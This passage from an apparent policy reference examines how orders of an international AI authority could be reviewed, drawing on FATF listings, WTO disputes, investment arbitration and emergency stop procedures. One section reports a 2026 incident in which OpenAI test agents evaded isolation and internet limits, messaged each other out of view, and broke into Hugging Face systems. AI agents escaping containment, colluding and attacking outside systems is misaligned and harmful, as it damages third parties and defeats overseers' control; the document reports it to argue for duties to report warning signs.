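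A listed state's best chance of review may be to challenge the European Commission's own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the Task Force's. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Venezuela, as a state, could challenge EU sanctions that affected it directly, and a listed state might try the same route. It would have to show that a duty placed on European banks directly affects the state itself, and it is far from certain that it could.

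### Members bargain

Like the nuclear agency's Board, the plenary is made up of governments, and because it decides by consensus, bargaining matters more than votes. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed grey-listing Pakistan over terrorist financing. Press reports at the time said that China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected at first, which was enough to stop the proposal because in practice it takes three objections to block a decision. When China and Saudi Arabia gave way, Turkey could not block it alone, and Pakistan went on the list in June.

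The proposal used the nomination route, so the Task Force listed Pakistan more than a year before its regional body adopted a new evaluation of the country. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan took this as proof of political motives. But Pakistan did very poorly in the 2019 evaluation, and militant groups under UN sanctions had raised money there quite openly. Pakistan completed 34 required actions and left the list in October 2022. The listing was probably justified, but the way the Task Force reached it gave Pakistan good reason to doubt that.

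States still bargain over removals. Japan wanted Myanmar taken off the black list to make business there easier, according to a Reuters report, *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026). At least one other large Asian country supported this. The Task Force's secretariat said the discussions were confidential. Myanmar stayed on the list, and the plenary strengthened its statement on the country's scam centres, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Commercial interests did not prevail this time, but outsiders cannot tell how close they came.

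### Who has a seat, and who ends up on the list

None of the 18 grey-listed jurisdictions is itself a member of the Task Force. Most belong to a regional body that evaluates them under much the same rules, and experts from the region help to assess their plans. Under the 2024 procedures, however, the review of all countries remains "an FATF-led process". The Task Force has begun to invite guests. Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya as guests in October 2025 (FATF, 2025), and Kenya was on the grey list at the time. Guests can speak for their regions but do not take part in consensus decisions.

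Membership does not completely protect a state from being listed. Turkey spent almost three years on the grey list from 2021, and South Africa more than two and a half from 2023. The old list of non-cooperative countries could not include members such as Turkey, which joined in 1991.

The more serious complaint is that the criteria mostly catch countries too poor to run the system the Recommendations describe. Six of the 18 (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) were least developed countries when the Task Force listed them. Giles Thomson, its president, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in such countries had received the lowest grade. These grades may be accurate and still be a bad guide to where criminals keep their money, since little of the world's dirty money passes through South Sudan.

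The 2024 changes respond directly to this criticism, and the Task Force expected them to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in the current round. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, said the Task Force should also hold big financial centres to higher standards (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). One of the first large tests is the evaluation of the United States, which the October 2026 plenary adopted and the Task Force will publish in December. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their true owners to the government, although the Task Force requires Lebanon to find out who owns companies. The exemption alone would not put the United States on the list, because the thresholds are based on failings across the whole system, but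 if the report treats it lightly, Lebanon will have reason to complain of unequal treatment.

### Lists that follow from the list

The Task Force does not ask banks to run extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, but the EU requires them for most such countries. The EU's own list covers only countries outside the EU, so Bulgaria never appeared on it during its three years on the grey list. Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did, and Минфин reports that they remain on it after the Task Force removed them from the grey list. European banks must continue the extra checks until the EU revises its list. The Task Force does not control the EU, but the European Commission is a member of the Task Force and knows in advance how the EU will respond to a listing.

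Britain has shown that a government can avoid this by attaching legal duties only to the black list. Banks may still react to a grey-listing even when the law doesn't require it, because a compliance officer gains nothing by taking a risk on a small foreign client. A shipping firm in Beirut with perfect accounts then suffers for its government's failings, and it can't contest the listing as its own because only the state is listed.

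### A list of unsafe jurisdictions for AI

The idea is attractive because an AI authority could publish a similar list before any treaty gave it power to issue stop orders. A scheme to certify whole jurisdictions, as Trager and colleagues propose, would in effect create such a list, since anyone could see which countries were uncertified. Chipmakers and cloud companies would play the role that banks play under the Task Force's list. They might refuse to serve a careful laboratory in Nairobi because Kenya's regulator had failed an evaluation, and the laboratory would have no order from the authority to challenge.

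An AI authority would also need to act faster than the Task Force, which evaluates countries in six-year rounds and gives them at least a year to fix problems. A country could fill a data centre with chips in months. The authority would therefore be tempted to rely on nominations by its members, which the Task Force used against Pakistan and which have the weakest safeguards. Drafters could allow urgent nominations only if the nominating state gives the accused country its grounds and an outside panel confirms within weeks that the country meets the published criteria for listing.

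A size threshold would suit AI better than it suits finance. Large training runs need large clusters, so the authority could exempt most poor countries by listing only jurisdictions with more than a set number of advanced chips. The countries above the threshold would include the United States and China, which would also have the most influence over the list. The Task Force at first listed only non-members and took ten years to adopt a system that could list its own members. An AI authority would need to be able to list its members from the start.

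The authority's members should also agree on what happens when a country is removed from the list. If each government kept its own list of countries barred from receiving chips, a country could satisfy the authority and still wait months for those governments to lift their restrictions. A treaty clause could end the restrictions automatically on the day of removal, unless a government gives separate reasons for keeping its own.

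## Could trade or investment tribunals review a ban on an AI model?

A country on the Financial Action Task Force's list has no tribunal to appeal to. But a government that closes its market because of an international list or order has taken a trade measure, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints about those. Investment treaties also let companies bring claims without their government's help. Trade panels and investment tribunals can only judge the state that carries out an AI authority's order, not the authority itself.

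### Whose ban is it?

Only the WTO's 166 members, nearly all of which are states, can bring a WTO dispute, and only against each other. A developer whose model a foreign country has banned therefore depends on its own government to bring a case.

The state that enforces the ban could not avoid responsibility by blaming the authority. When India complained about Turkish quotas on its textiles, Turkey replied that the quotas followed from its customs union with the European Community. A WTO panel rejected this argument in 1999 because Turkey had imposed the quotas itself. An AI treaty would also offer little defence against a country outside it. In a dispute over genetically modified crops, the European Community relied on a biosafety treaty that the United States had not joined. The panel held in 2006 that it did not have to take account of a treaty that not all WTO members had joined.

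Most bans would breach at least one WTO duty. Shang and Du's *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* includes among these the duties to treat all members alike, to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones, and not to block imports or exports. If customers use the model over the internet, the rules on services apply. Under those rules, a state must admit foreign suppliers and treat them like local ones only in the sectors it has agreed to open. Shang and Du conclude that the outcome of a dispute over AI restrictions would depend on whether the state has a justification.

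### The timetable

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle in private | 60 days; 20 in urgent cases |
| Panel | Usually three experts hear both governments and report | Six months, nine at most; three in urgent cases |
| Appeal | The Appellate Body reviews points of law | 60 days, 90 at most |
| Compliance | The losing state changes or withdraws the measure | A "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months |
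| Retaliation | If it does not, the winner may raise tariffs on its goods | 60 days for arbitrators to settle a dispute over the amount |

A WTO case is supposed to take about a year without an appeal and 15 months with one, but most take longer. Ukraine waited two years and seven months for a panel report on Russia's transit restrictions. Rulings apply only to the future, so the winner gets no damages for sales its companies have already lost. The American order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, shorter than even the consultation period for urgent cases.

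### Appeals to a court without judges

The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States has blocked all new appointments since 2017, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. In December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with fewer than the three members it needs to hear an appeal. The EU dates the loss of guaranteed binding two-tier dispute settlement to 11 December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026).

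A panel's report binds nobody until the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. A state that loses can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, whose seats are all vacant. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel reports have gone "into the void" this way. On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies, for the 95th time. It also appealed a panel ruling against its clean-energy tax credits to the same body, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Ministers met in Cameroon a month later, where dispute settlement reform was a "footnote", according to Seun (2026) in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*.

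Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which they agree that arbitrators will hear any appeal between them. Sixteen participants issued its founding statement in 2020 (reproduced in WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*). The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries, and took less than three months. By the time of a joint statement of 28 March 2026, there were 34 participants, including Britain, Canada, China, the EU and Japan (WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System*, 2026). Barbados was the 60th WTO member to join, counting the EU's states individually (Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes*).

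Canada and China belong to the MPIA, an interim appeal arrangement among some WTO members, but the United States, India and Russia do not. If Canada banned a Chinese model, China could therefore get a final ruling. If Canada banned an American model and lost before a WTO panel, it could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The United States would be poorly placed to object because it has blocked appointments to that body.

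### The security exception

A state challenged over an AI ban would probably argue first that it acted to protect its security. The WTO's rules on goods let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a few listed circumstances, including trade in arms or military supplies and "war or other emergency in international relations". The rules on services contain nearly the same exception.

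Governments avoided asking how far a WTO panel could review a security claim until Ukraine sued Russia. After the conflict between them began in 2014, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine a security claim, and the United States took a similar position as a third party. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that it could review the claim, but still found for Russia.

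Under that ruling, the panel decides for itself whether there was an emergency and whether the state acted during it. An emergency means, roughly, armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The state decides what its essential security interests are and whether the measure is necessary, as long as it acts in good faith. The measure must have some plausible connection with the emergency. The state must also describe the interest clearly enough for the panel to understand it, and must explain more when the situation is less like war.

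Under this test, a Chinese ban on an American model might pass if relations were bad enough, though panels have since rejected weak claims. In December 2022, WTO panels found that tensions over global excess steel capacity were not grave enough to justify American tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so the rulings have not taken effect.

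A ban on a developer from a friendly country is much harder to justify as a response to an emergency. Suppose Canada enforces the authority's order against a Japanese firm. Canada and Japan have no quarrel, so Canada would have to argue that the model itself had caused the emergency. That could work if the model was carrying out cyberattacks in several countries, because the definition covers general instability. It would probably fail if the authority only predicted that a training run would become dangerous, because the state has to act "in time of" an emergency and the emergency would not yet have begun.

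A separate clause excuses actions a member takes to meet its UN Charter duties to maintain peace and security. A Security Council resolution backing the authority's orders would therefore be a strong defence, but any permanent member could veto it.

Canada's better argument would be the general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect human life or public order. Under these exceptions, the panel itself examines whether the measure is necessary, whether a milder one would have worked as well, and whether the state treats its own companies the same way. The United States lost a 2005 case over its ban on foreign internet gambling partly because one of its laws appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. The Appellate Body's shrimp ruling, which also concerned these exceptions, required the United States to hear the exporting countries, so a ban that gave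 the developer no chance to reply would be harder to defend.

### When the science is uncertain

WTO judges have dealt with disputed risks most often in cases about food. In 1989 the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets each member decide how much risk to accept, including none, but requires it to base its restrictions on a risk assessment.

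In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body ruled against the European ban on hormone-treated beef. The Europeans had general studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but no assessment of the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert put the risk at up to one in a million. The judges held that his single opinion, which was not based on research into such residues, was not enough. They accepted that a government may follow a respected minority of scientists over the majority.

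The food agreement doesn't apply to AI, but a panel judging the necessity of an AI ban would probably reason similarly. General reports that advanced models could help people make weapons would resemble the general cancer studies. Tests of the particular model would be stronger evidence. A compute threshold would be less direct evidence of danger than even the general reports, because it does not test what the model can do.

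Article 5.7 of the same agreement lets a member act provisionally on the information available when the evidence is insufficient, but the member must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time. The European Community did not use this rule in 1998 because it regarded its ban as permanent. In a 2003 case about Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body held that the rule applies only when there is too little evidence to assess the risk, not when scientists have plenty of evidence but remain uncertain.

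A new AI model could often meet that condition, since nobody outside the company may have tested it. A halt of a few weeks while independent laboratories run tests would closely follow the logic of Article 5.7, but a ban that the authority renewed every month without commissioning any tests would not.

The European Community kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing at the WTO. From 1999 the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and the two sides settled in 2009 with a quota for hormone-free beef. A state convinced that a model was dangerous could also lose, keep its ban and accept the tariffs. This partly answers the worry that trade panels would let dangerous models in, though a small economy could withstand much less retaliation than the Europeans.

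### How a standard can protect a ban

A state can defend a rule more easily if it follows an international standard. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers rules about product characteristics. It presumes that a rule does not restrict trade unnecessarily if the rule serves a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security, and follows a relevant international standard. The complaining state then has to prove the opposite. If the AI authority's thresholds and testing methods counted as standards, a state that applied them would not have to justify each one itself.

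The authority's standards would count as international standards under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) only if the authority was open to all WTO members. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to accept an agreement on dolphin-safe tuna fishing as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. Rules that follow an international standard are presumed not to be unnecessary obstacles to trade, but this presumption gives no protection against a charge of discrimination, so a state could not apply the standard to foreign models alone. The TBT agreement also covers goods, while most customers use AI models as online services. Under the weaker rules on services, panels need only take international standards into account when they judge certain licensing and technical requirements.

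Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, lists whether the agreement covers AI at all as an unresolved problem. She counted 31 AI standards published by one joint committee of the two main standards organisations, and more than 100 by the UN's telecommunications agency. Most of these standards cover topics such as terminology and risk management, so a government could not cite them as a reason to shut a model down.

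The agreement also requires members to notify foreign governments of draft rules that could affect trade and to accept written comments. Several members have already announced AI rules this way. But a stop order against one company probably doesn't count as such a rule, and governments can skip the advance notice when a safety problem is urgent.

### A company sues a state

In an investment treaty, two or more states promise to protect each other's investors. Most of these treaties let an investor take the host state to arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group.

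To bring an investment claim, the developer needs an investment in the country, such as a data centre or a subsidiary. If it only sells access over the internet from abroad, it probably has no claim. A developer with an investment could argue that the ban amounts to expropriation because it destroys the business, even if the company keeps its building. It could also allege a breach of fair and equitable treatment, for example because the state acted arbitrarily or refused to hear the company before closing it down.

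*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) is the best precedent for a state that enforces the authority's order. Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to a single variant and required health warnings on 80 per cent of the packet. Philip Morris brought the case in 2010 under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, seeking about $22 million. The tribunal dismissed every claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. It held that Uruguay had acted in good faith and within its ordinary power to protect public health, and that it could rely on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and the evidence behind it without running its own studies. One arbitrator dissented over the single-variant rule, which no other country had adopted.

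A state following an AI authority could likewise argue that it relied on a treaty body's expertise. The comparison is weaker if the authority keeps its evidence secret, because the research on smoking was public and extensive. A public purpose also does not always protect a state from liability. Tanzania cancelled a Swedish company's sugar cane project in 2016, saying it would harm wildlife, and the company won $164.6 million in 2022, according to *Sweden*, a list of cases kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

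The Swedish power company Vattenfall brought a claim more like one an AI developer might bring over a closed data centre. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany passed a law to end nuclear power by 2022, and Vattenfall had shares in two of its reactors. The company claimed €4.7 billion in 2012. The reactors stayed shut, but UNCTAD records a settlement of €1.425 billion and the end of the proceedings on 9 November 2021. Germany's constitutional court had by then twice found fault with the compensation for power companies, so the arbitration was only one of the pressures on Germany to settle.

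### Huawei and the Swedish 5G ban

Huawei's claim against Sweden is the case to watch because it concerns a ban on a technology company over harm that officials feared but had not seen. In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator barred equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks and required operators to remove the companies' existing equipment from certain core functions by January 2025. The head of Sweden's security service said the Chinese state was conducting cyber espionage, and Huawei answered that there was no factual basis for calling the company a threat. A Stockholm court suspended the restrictions within weeks, and the regulator postponed its 5G auction (Gazeta's *Tribunal suspende restrição a Huawei, e Suécia adia leilão de 5G*). A higher court soon lifted the suspension, and the auction went ahead in January 2021. Huawei then lost in the lower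 court and again on appeal, according to TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*.

Huawei began arbitration against Sweden in January 2022 under a 1982 China-Sweden treaty (International Arbitration Database, *Huawei v Sweden*). It claims 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, about $569 million, for indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and treatment worse than local companies received. In April 2023 the tribunal refused Sweden's request to split the case into stages (Transnational Dispute Management, *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v Kingdom of Sweden ICSID Case No. ARB/22/2*, 2023). It held the hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. Each side could then file further arguments of up to 135,000 words, and the last submissions on costs were due in June 2025 (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 8*, 2024). No award appears to be public as of early December 2026,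 nearly five years after Huawei filed.

Telecoms operators have also sought compensation in national courts. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment, finding that the removal order went beyond regulation (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). A hospital or bank that had built its systems on a banned AI model might bring a similar claim in a country with similar law.

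### Is investment arbitration a good substitute for an appeal?

In investment arbitration, the developer can bring a claim in its own name, and the arbitrators examine the facts and can award compensation for past losses. States also find these awards hard to avoid. On 4 March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that Spain and Zimbabwe could not use state immunity to stop English courts from registering ICSID awards against them, according to Mondaq's *State Immunity And ICSID Awards* (2026). But a winner may struggle to collect, because much state property remains immune from seizure.

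Compensation does not put a banned model back into use, however. The state that enforced the ban also has to pay it, even if the mistake was the authority's. A poor country might hesitate to enforce an order against a company that could claim more than the government's annual budget. Even New Zealand, a wealthy country, delayed its plain packaging law for cigarettes while Philip Morris was suing Australia over a similar one. An AI treaty could reduce this pressure with a common fund that pays when a state has faithfully carried out an order that turns out to be wrong.

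States can also exclude such claims. The trans-Pacific trade agreement of 2018 lets its members refuse arbitration over tobacco controls, and an AI treaty could contain a similar clause for the authority's orders. The clause would not bind countries outside the treaty, so their companies would keep their rights under older agreements. A clause in one agreement is also not always enough. On 26 June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court held that an investor can sometimes use a promise of equally favourable treatment to borrow an arbitration clause from another treaty (Mondaq's *MFN Clauses Can Be Used To Import Dispute Resolution Clauses* (2026)). Drafters would have to rule out such borrowing expressly.

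Many developers have no investment treaty under which to challenge a ban. The United States has no treaty with China, Britain, France, Germany or Japan that lets companies bring investment claims against the host government. A company can sometimes gain protection by owning its data centre through a subsidiary in another country, but it must do so early. Philip Morris lost its case against Australia in 2015 because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when the dispute was already foreseeable.

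### The reform talks

Governments have been negotiating changes to investment arbitration since 2017 in a working group of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). They plan to finish in 2027, according to ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission adopted supplementary rules for conducting cases. The 11 provisions cover matters such as evidence, interim measures and outside funding of claims, and most strengthen the position of states (ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026)). The Commission also finished the statute of an advisory centre to help mainly poorer countries with investment disputes. It sent the text to the General Assembly without naming a seat, because Bangkok and Rabat are both still candidates.

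The larger plan is for permanent judges to replace arbitrators chosen by the parties. In September 2025 the working group decided on separate statutes for a first-tier body and an appellate one (UNCITRAL, 2026), and it is still negotiating both. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a broad scope for counterclaims but postponed deciding how to calculate damages. Through a counterclaim, a state could demand compensation for harm caused by the developer's model. The method for calculating damages could matter even more, because much of an AI company's value lies in profits it has not yet made.

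Mehranvar (2025), in *ISDS Reform Without Remedy*, found that governments were divided in April 2025 over whether investors should have to go to local courts first and how to protect the right to regulate. A strong clause protecting that right would make an AI ban much easier to defend.

### State A bans a model from state B

Suppose a developer from state B owns a data centre in state A and sells its model there. The authority finds the model dangerous, and state A shuts down the data centre and blocks the model. Both states belong to the MPIA, and their investment treaty does not mention AI.

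| Who sues | Where | For what | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | State A's courts | Suspension of the ban, then its annulment | Weeks for a suspension; under two years for the Swedish courts' rulings on Huawei |
| Customers in state A | State A's courts | The cost of replacing the model | Depends on national law |
| State B | A WTO panel, then MPIA arbitrators | A ruling that state A must lift or change the ban, and tariffs if it refuses | About 15 months on paper, plus up to 15 to comply |
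| The developer | An investment tribunal | Damages from state A | Six years in Philip Morris, nine in Vattenfall, nearly five so far in Huawei |

Of these, only state A's courts could save the model, so the developer should go to them at once. It should read the investment treaty before it files, because some treaties make a company choose between local courts and arbitration. State B can ask for urgent consultations in the same week, and its diplomats may achieve more in them than a panel would two years later.

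If state B won at the WTO, state A would have to either lift the ban and break the AI treaty, or keep the ban and face retaliatory tariffs. WTO members dealt with a similar problem in 2003, when they granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process, a scheme that bars trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it. They could do the same for an AI treaty. However, they normally decide by consensus, so one large exporter of AI services could block the waiver. A waiver would also remove state B's legal grounds for complaint. Members could make the waiver conditional on the authority giving developers their own right of appeal.

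## Can an authority stop a training run first and hear the developer later?

A developer's quickest remedy for a banned model is to have a national court suspend the ban, which can take weeks. That is slow for a developer with an idle data centre, but it may also be too long for an authority that has to win its case before it can halt a dangerous run. Several existing bodies can act before a hearing. Under the *Kadi* rulings, the EU can freeze assets without warning. The World Bank usually suspends a firm when it sends the notice of proceedings, and the European Commission can impose interim measures.

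### How fast could the danger arrive?

A month-long hearing could outlast a small training run, since the smallest runs that need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues take about a week on sixteen chips. The largest runs last months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic, because a developer that waited would get better chips and methods for its money. As runs approach that length, the argument for stopping them before a hearing weakens, since an authority could hear the developer in the first weeks and still have time to stop the run.

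However, the danger may arrive long before the run ends. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Each test used agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, which OpenAI meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 July and extended their access over the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

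METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents had started communicating on 8 July, three days before the attack, and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact took part. An authority that had noticed the first messages would have had three days to act, enough for a written exchange with the developer at most.

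But the incident is a weaker argument against hearings because nobody noticed in time. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack a day later. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, during training. On 4 July agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage, but OpenAI restarted its tests after repairs because the people in charge did not know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company failed to act on. If OpenAI had reported the May events to an authority, the authority would have had about six weeks to hear the company before the attack. A duty to report such signs would probably have helped more than a power to skip the hearing.

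### Spoiled poultry and strip mines

American courts have long let officials act before a hearing when public safety is at stake. In 1906 Chicago's health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered putrid, so they could destroy it. When the company refused, the city blocked its business. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep in storage for three more months, leaving the city plenty of time for a hearing.

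In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled for the city in a dispute over poultry, holding that lawmakers could largely decide whether to require a hearing before inspectors destroyed unfit food. The owner could still sue afterwards, and the inspectors' opinion would not bind the court. If the poultry had been wholesome, the officials would have had to pay for it. The case is a poor precedent for deleting a model without a hearing first, because a developer could not count on being able to sue an authority with immunity.

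*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a federal law that required inspectors to stop a coal strip mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or threatened serious environmental damage. Mining companies objected that they got no hearing first, and a lower court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, partly because the hearing came soon afterwards. Officials had to answer a company's request for temporary relief within five days, and a stop order lapsed after 30 days unless they held a hearing at or near the mine.

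The Court also thought the law defined danger specifically enough to limit mistakes. Part of the test was whether a rational person would accept the danger for as long as it took to fix the problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows a run to be paused for "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, which gives an inspector much less guidance, and unlike a mining order, the pause has no time limit.

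### The aviation model

American aviation law provides the most detailed timetable for acting first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally has to hear a pilot or airline before it suspends or revokes their certificate, and an appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the U.S. Code allows a different sequence:

1. The FAA states its reasons and the order takes effect at once.
2. Within 48 hours, the pilot or airline may ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, to review whether there is an emergency.
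3. The Board rules within five days. If it finds no emergency, the operator can fly until the appeal ends.
4. The Board decides the appeal itself within 60 days. It can find the facts afresh.

The operator has ten days to file the appeal, and the hearing must finish within 30 days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. An operator that needs longer to prepare can waive the deadlines.

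The five-day review covers only whether the matter is urgent. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, a judge decides this without a hearing and assumes that the FAA's allegations are true. The operator may submit evidence that the matter is not urgent, but an operator who says the inspector checked the wrong aircraft will usually have to wait for the appeal. A developer who argued that the authority had miscounted its computation would be in the same position. The ruling on urgency is also final. In 2003 the NTSB explained that a second layer of review would be difficult, if not impossible, to fit into five days.

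AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that operators had filed 24 petitions by October 2000, about six months after Congress created the review, and that none won a suspension of the order. Judges rejected six for procedural mistakes such as late filing. This is a small sample from a period when operators could not contest the allegations at all, so it is weak evidence about the review today.

The record suggests that the FAA's emergency orders are usually right. *Aviation Safety* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, counted 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter operators between January 1987 and May 1991. Five, about 10 per cent, later ended in a reversal or a lesser penalty. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) examined 3,742 emergency cases that closed in the financial years 1990 to 1997. Over three-quarters ended with a suspension or revocation, and in fewer than 5 per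 cent the FAA dropped the case because it found no violation or too little evidence. These rates may understate the mistakes, since some operators may have given up without appealing.

Many of the emergencies were not urgent, however. In half of the cases in the 1998 study, the FAA issued the order more than about four months after learning of the violation, and in some it took over two years. Meanwhile the pilot or airline could keep flying. In 1990 the FAA also decided that it should generally revoke a certificate immediately if the holder was unqualified. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards.

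AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, still objects in *The FAA is Declaring Emergencies to Get Priority Handling from the NTSB* that the emergency route brings in rules that arguably favour the FAA. An AI authority would have the same temptation to call every case an emergency. A treaty could reduce this temptation by denying the emergency route to an authority that had known the relevant facts for more than, say, two weeks.

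### When is it better to act first?

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that the order is right, meaning that the run really is dangerous. Let H be the expected harm per day if a dangerous run continues, and C the cost per day of halting a harmless one. Waiting for a hearing costs p × H a day on average, and halting the run costs (1 − p) × C. Acting first is better when

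p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, proposed essentially the same formula for temporary court orders in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). All the figures below are invented, and they assume p is 2 per cent and a wrongful halt costs $20 million a day.

| | H = $5 billion a day | H = $500 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected daily harm if the run continues, p × H | $100 million | $10 million |
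| Expected daily cost of a wrongful halt, (1 − p) × C | $19.6 million | $19.6 million |
| Better choice | Stop first | Hear first |

Above the break-even point of $980 million a day, the authority should halt a run that is 98 per cent likely to be harmless.

The expected cost of error then depends on how long the review takes. If the authority stops the run first, that cost is 30 × $19.6 million, or $588 million, for a 30-day review and about $59 million for a three-day review. The speed of the review can matter more than whether it comes before or after the halt. With H at $5 billion, a three-day hearing before any halt would carry an expected harm of $300 million, about half the expected cost of stopping first and reviewing the order for a month.

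A long halt also appears to be expensive. Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year training methods become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. At those rates, a competitor that started a month later could get the same result for about 11 per cent less money, and one that started three days later could get it for about 1 per cent less.

### What the calculation leaves out

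Nobody knows p, and it can't be estimated from the aviation figures, because FAA inspectors mostly judge violations that have already happened, while an AI authority would often be predicting harm. A small error in p can change the result. With H at $500 million, the calculation favours hearing the developer first if p is 2 per cent, but stopping the run first if p is 4 per cent. The official who wants the order will usually be the one who estimates p, so someone else should check the estimate.

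Treating harm as a daily amount is also misleading, because a run may be harmless for two months and then become dangerous in an afternoon, and some harms, such as a leak of the model's weights, are irreversible. If the harm could include the deaths of most people, p × H will exceed the cost of almost any halt even when p is tiny, so the formula would justify nearly every order, including one based on a rumour. A treaty therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the feared harm grows.

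The formula covers one order at a time, but an authority would issue many. At p = 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 halts would be mistakes. Developers who expected that might hide their runs, making the dangerous ones harder to find. A single order could also cover a whole class of runs, and C would then be the combined cost of all of them. An authority could avoid review by letting an order lapse and reissuing it, and ten three-day halts cost a developer at least as much as one 30-day halt.

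If a training run can resume after a pause, C is mostly idle chips and lost time. Withdrawing a model already in use also hurts its customers, who may include hospitals and banks and may need days to switch to another model. But H is easier to estimate for a model in use, because the authority can see what the model is doing. The authority should do the calculation separately for each case, and for a model in use it should first consider blocking only the dangerous function.

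### Time limits compared

The procedures in this reference range from hours to years:

| Procedure | When the measure takes effect | Time to reply or challenge it | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation emergency order | At once | 48 hours to dispute the emergency, 10 days to appeal | 5 days on the emergency, 60 days on the appeal |
| US strip mining order | At once | No fixed limit for seeking temporary relief | 5 days on temporary relief; lapses after 30 days without a hearing |
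| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | At once | None set | None; withdrawn after 18 days |
| EU asset freeze under UN sanctions | At once for a first listing | 19 days in Kadi's relisting | 19 months and nearly four years in Kadi's two cases before the lower court |
| UN al-Qaeda and ISIL list | At once | No deadline for a petition | 12 to 14 months in recent cases |
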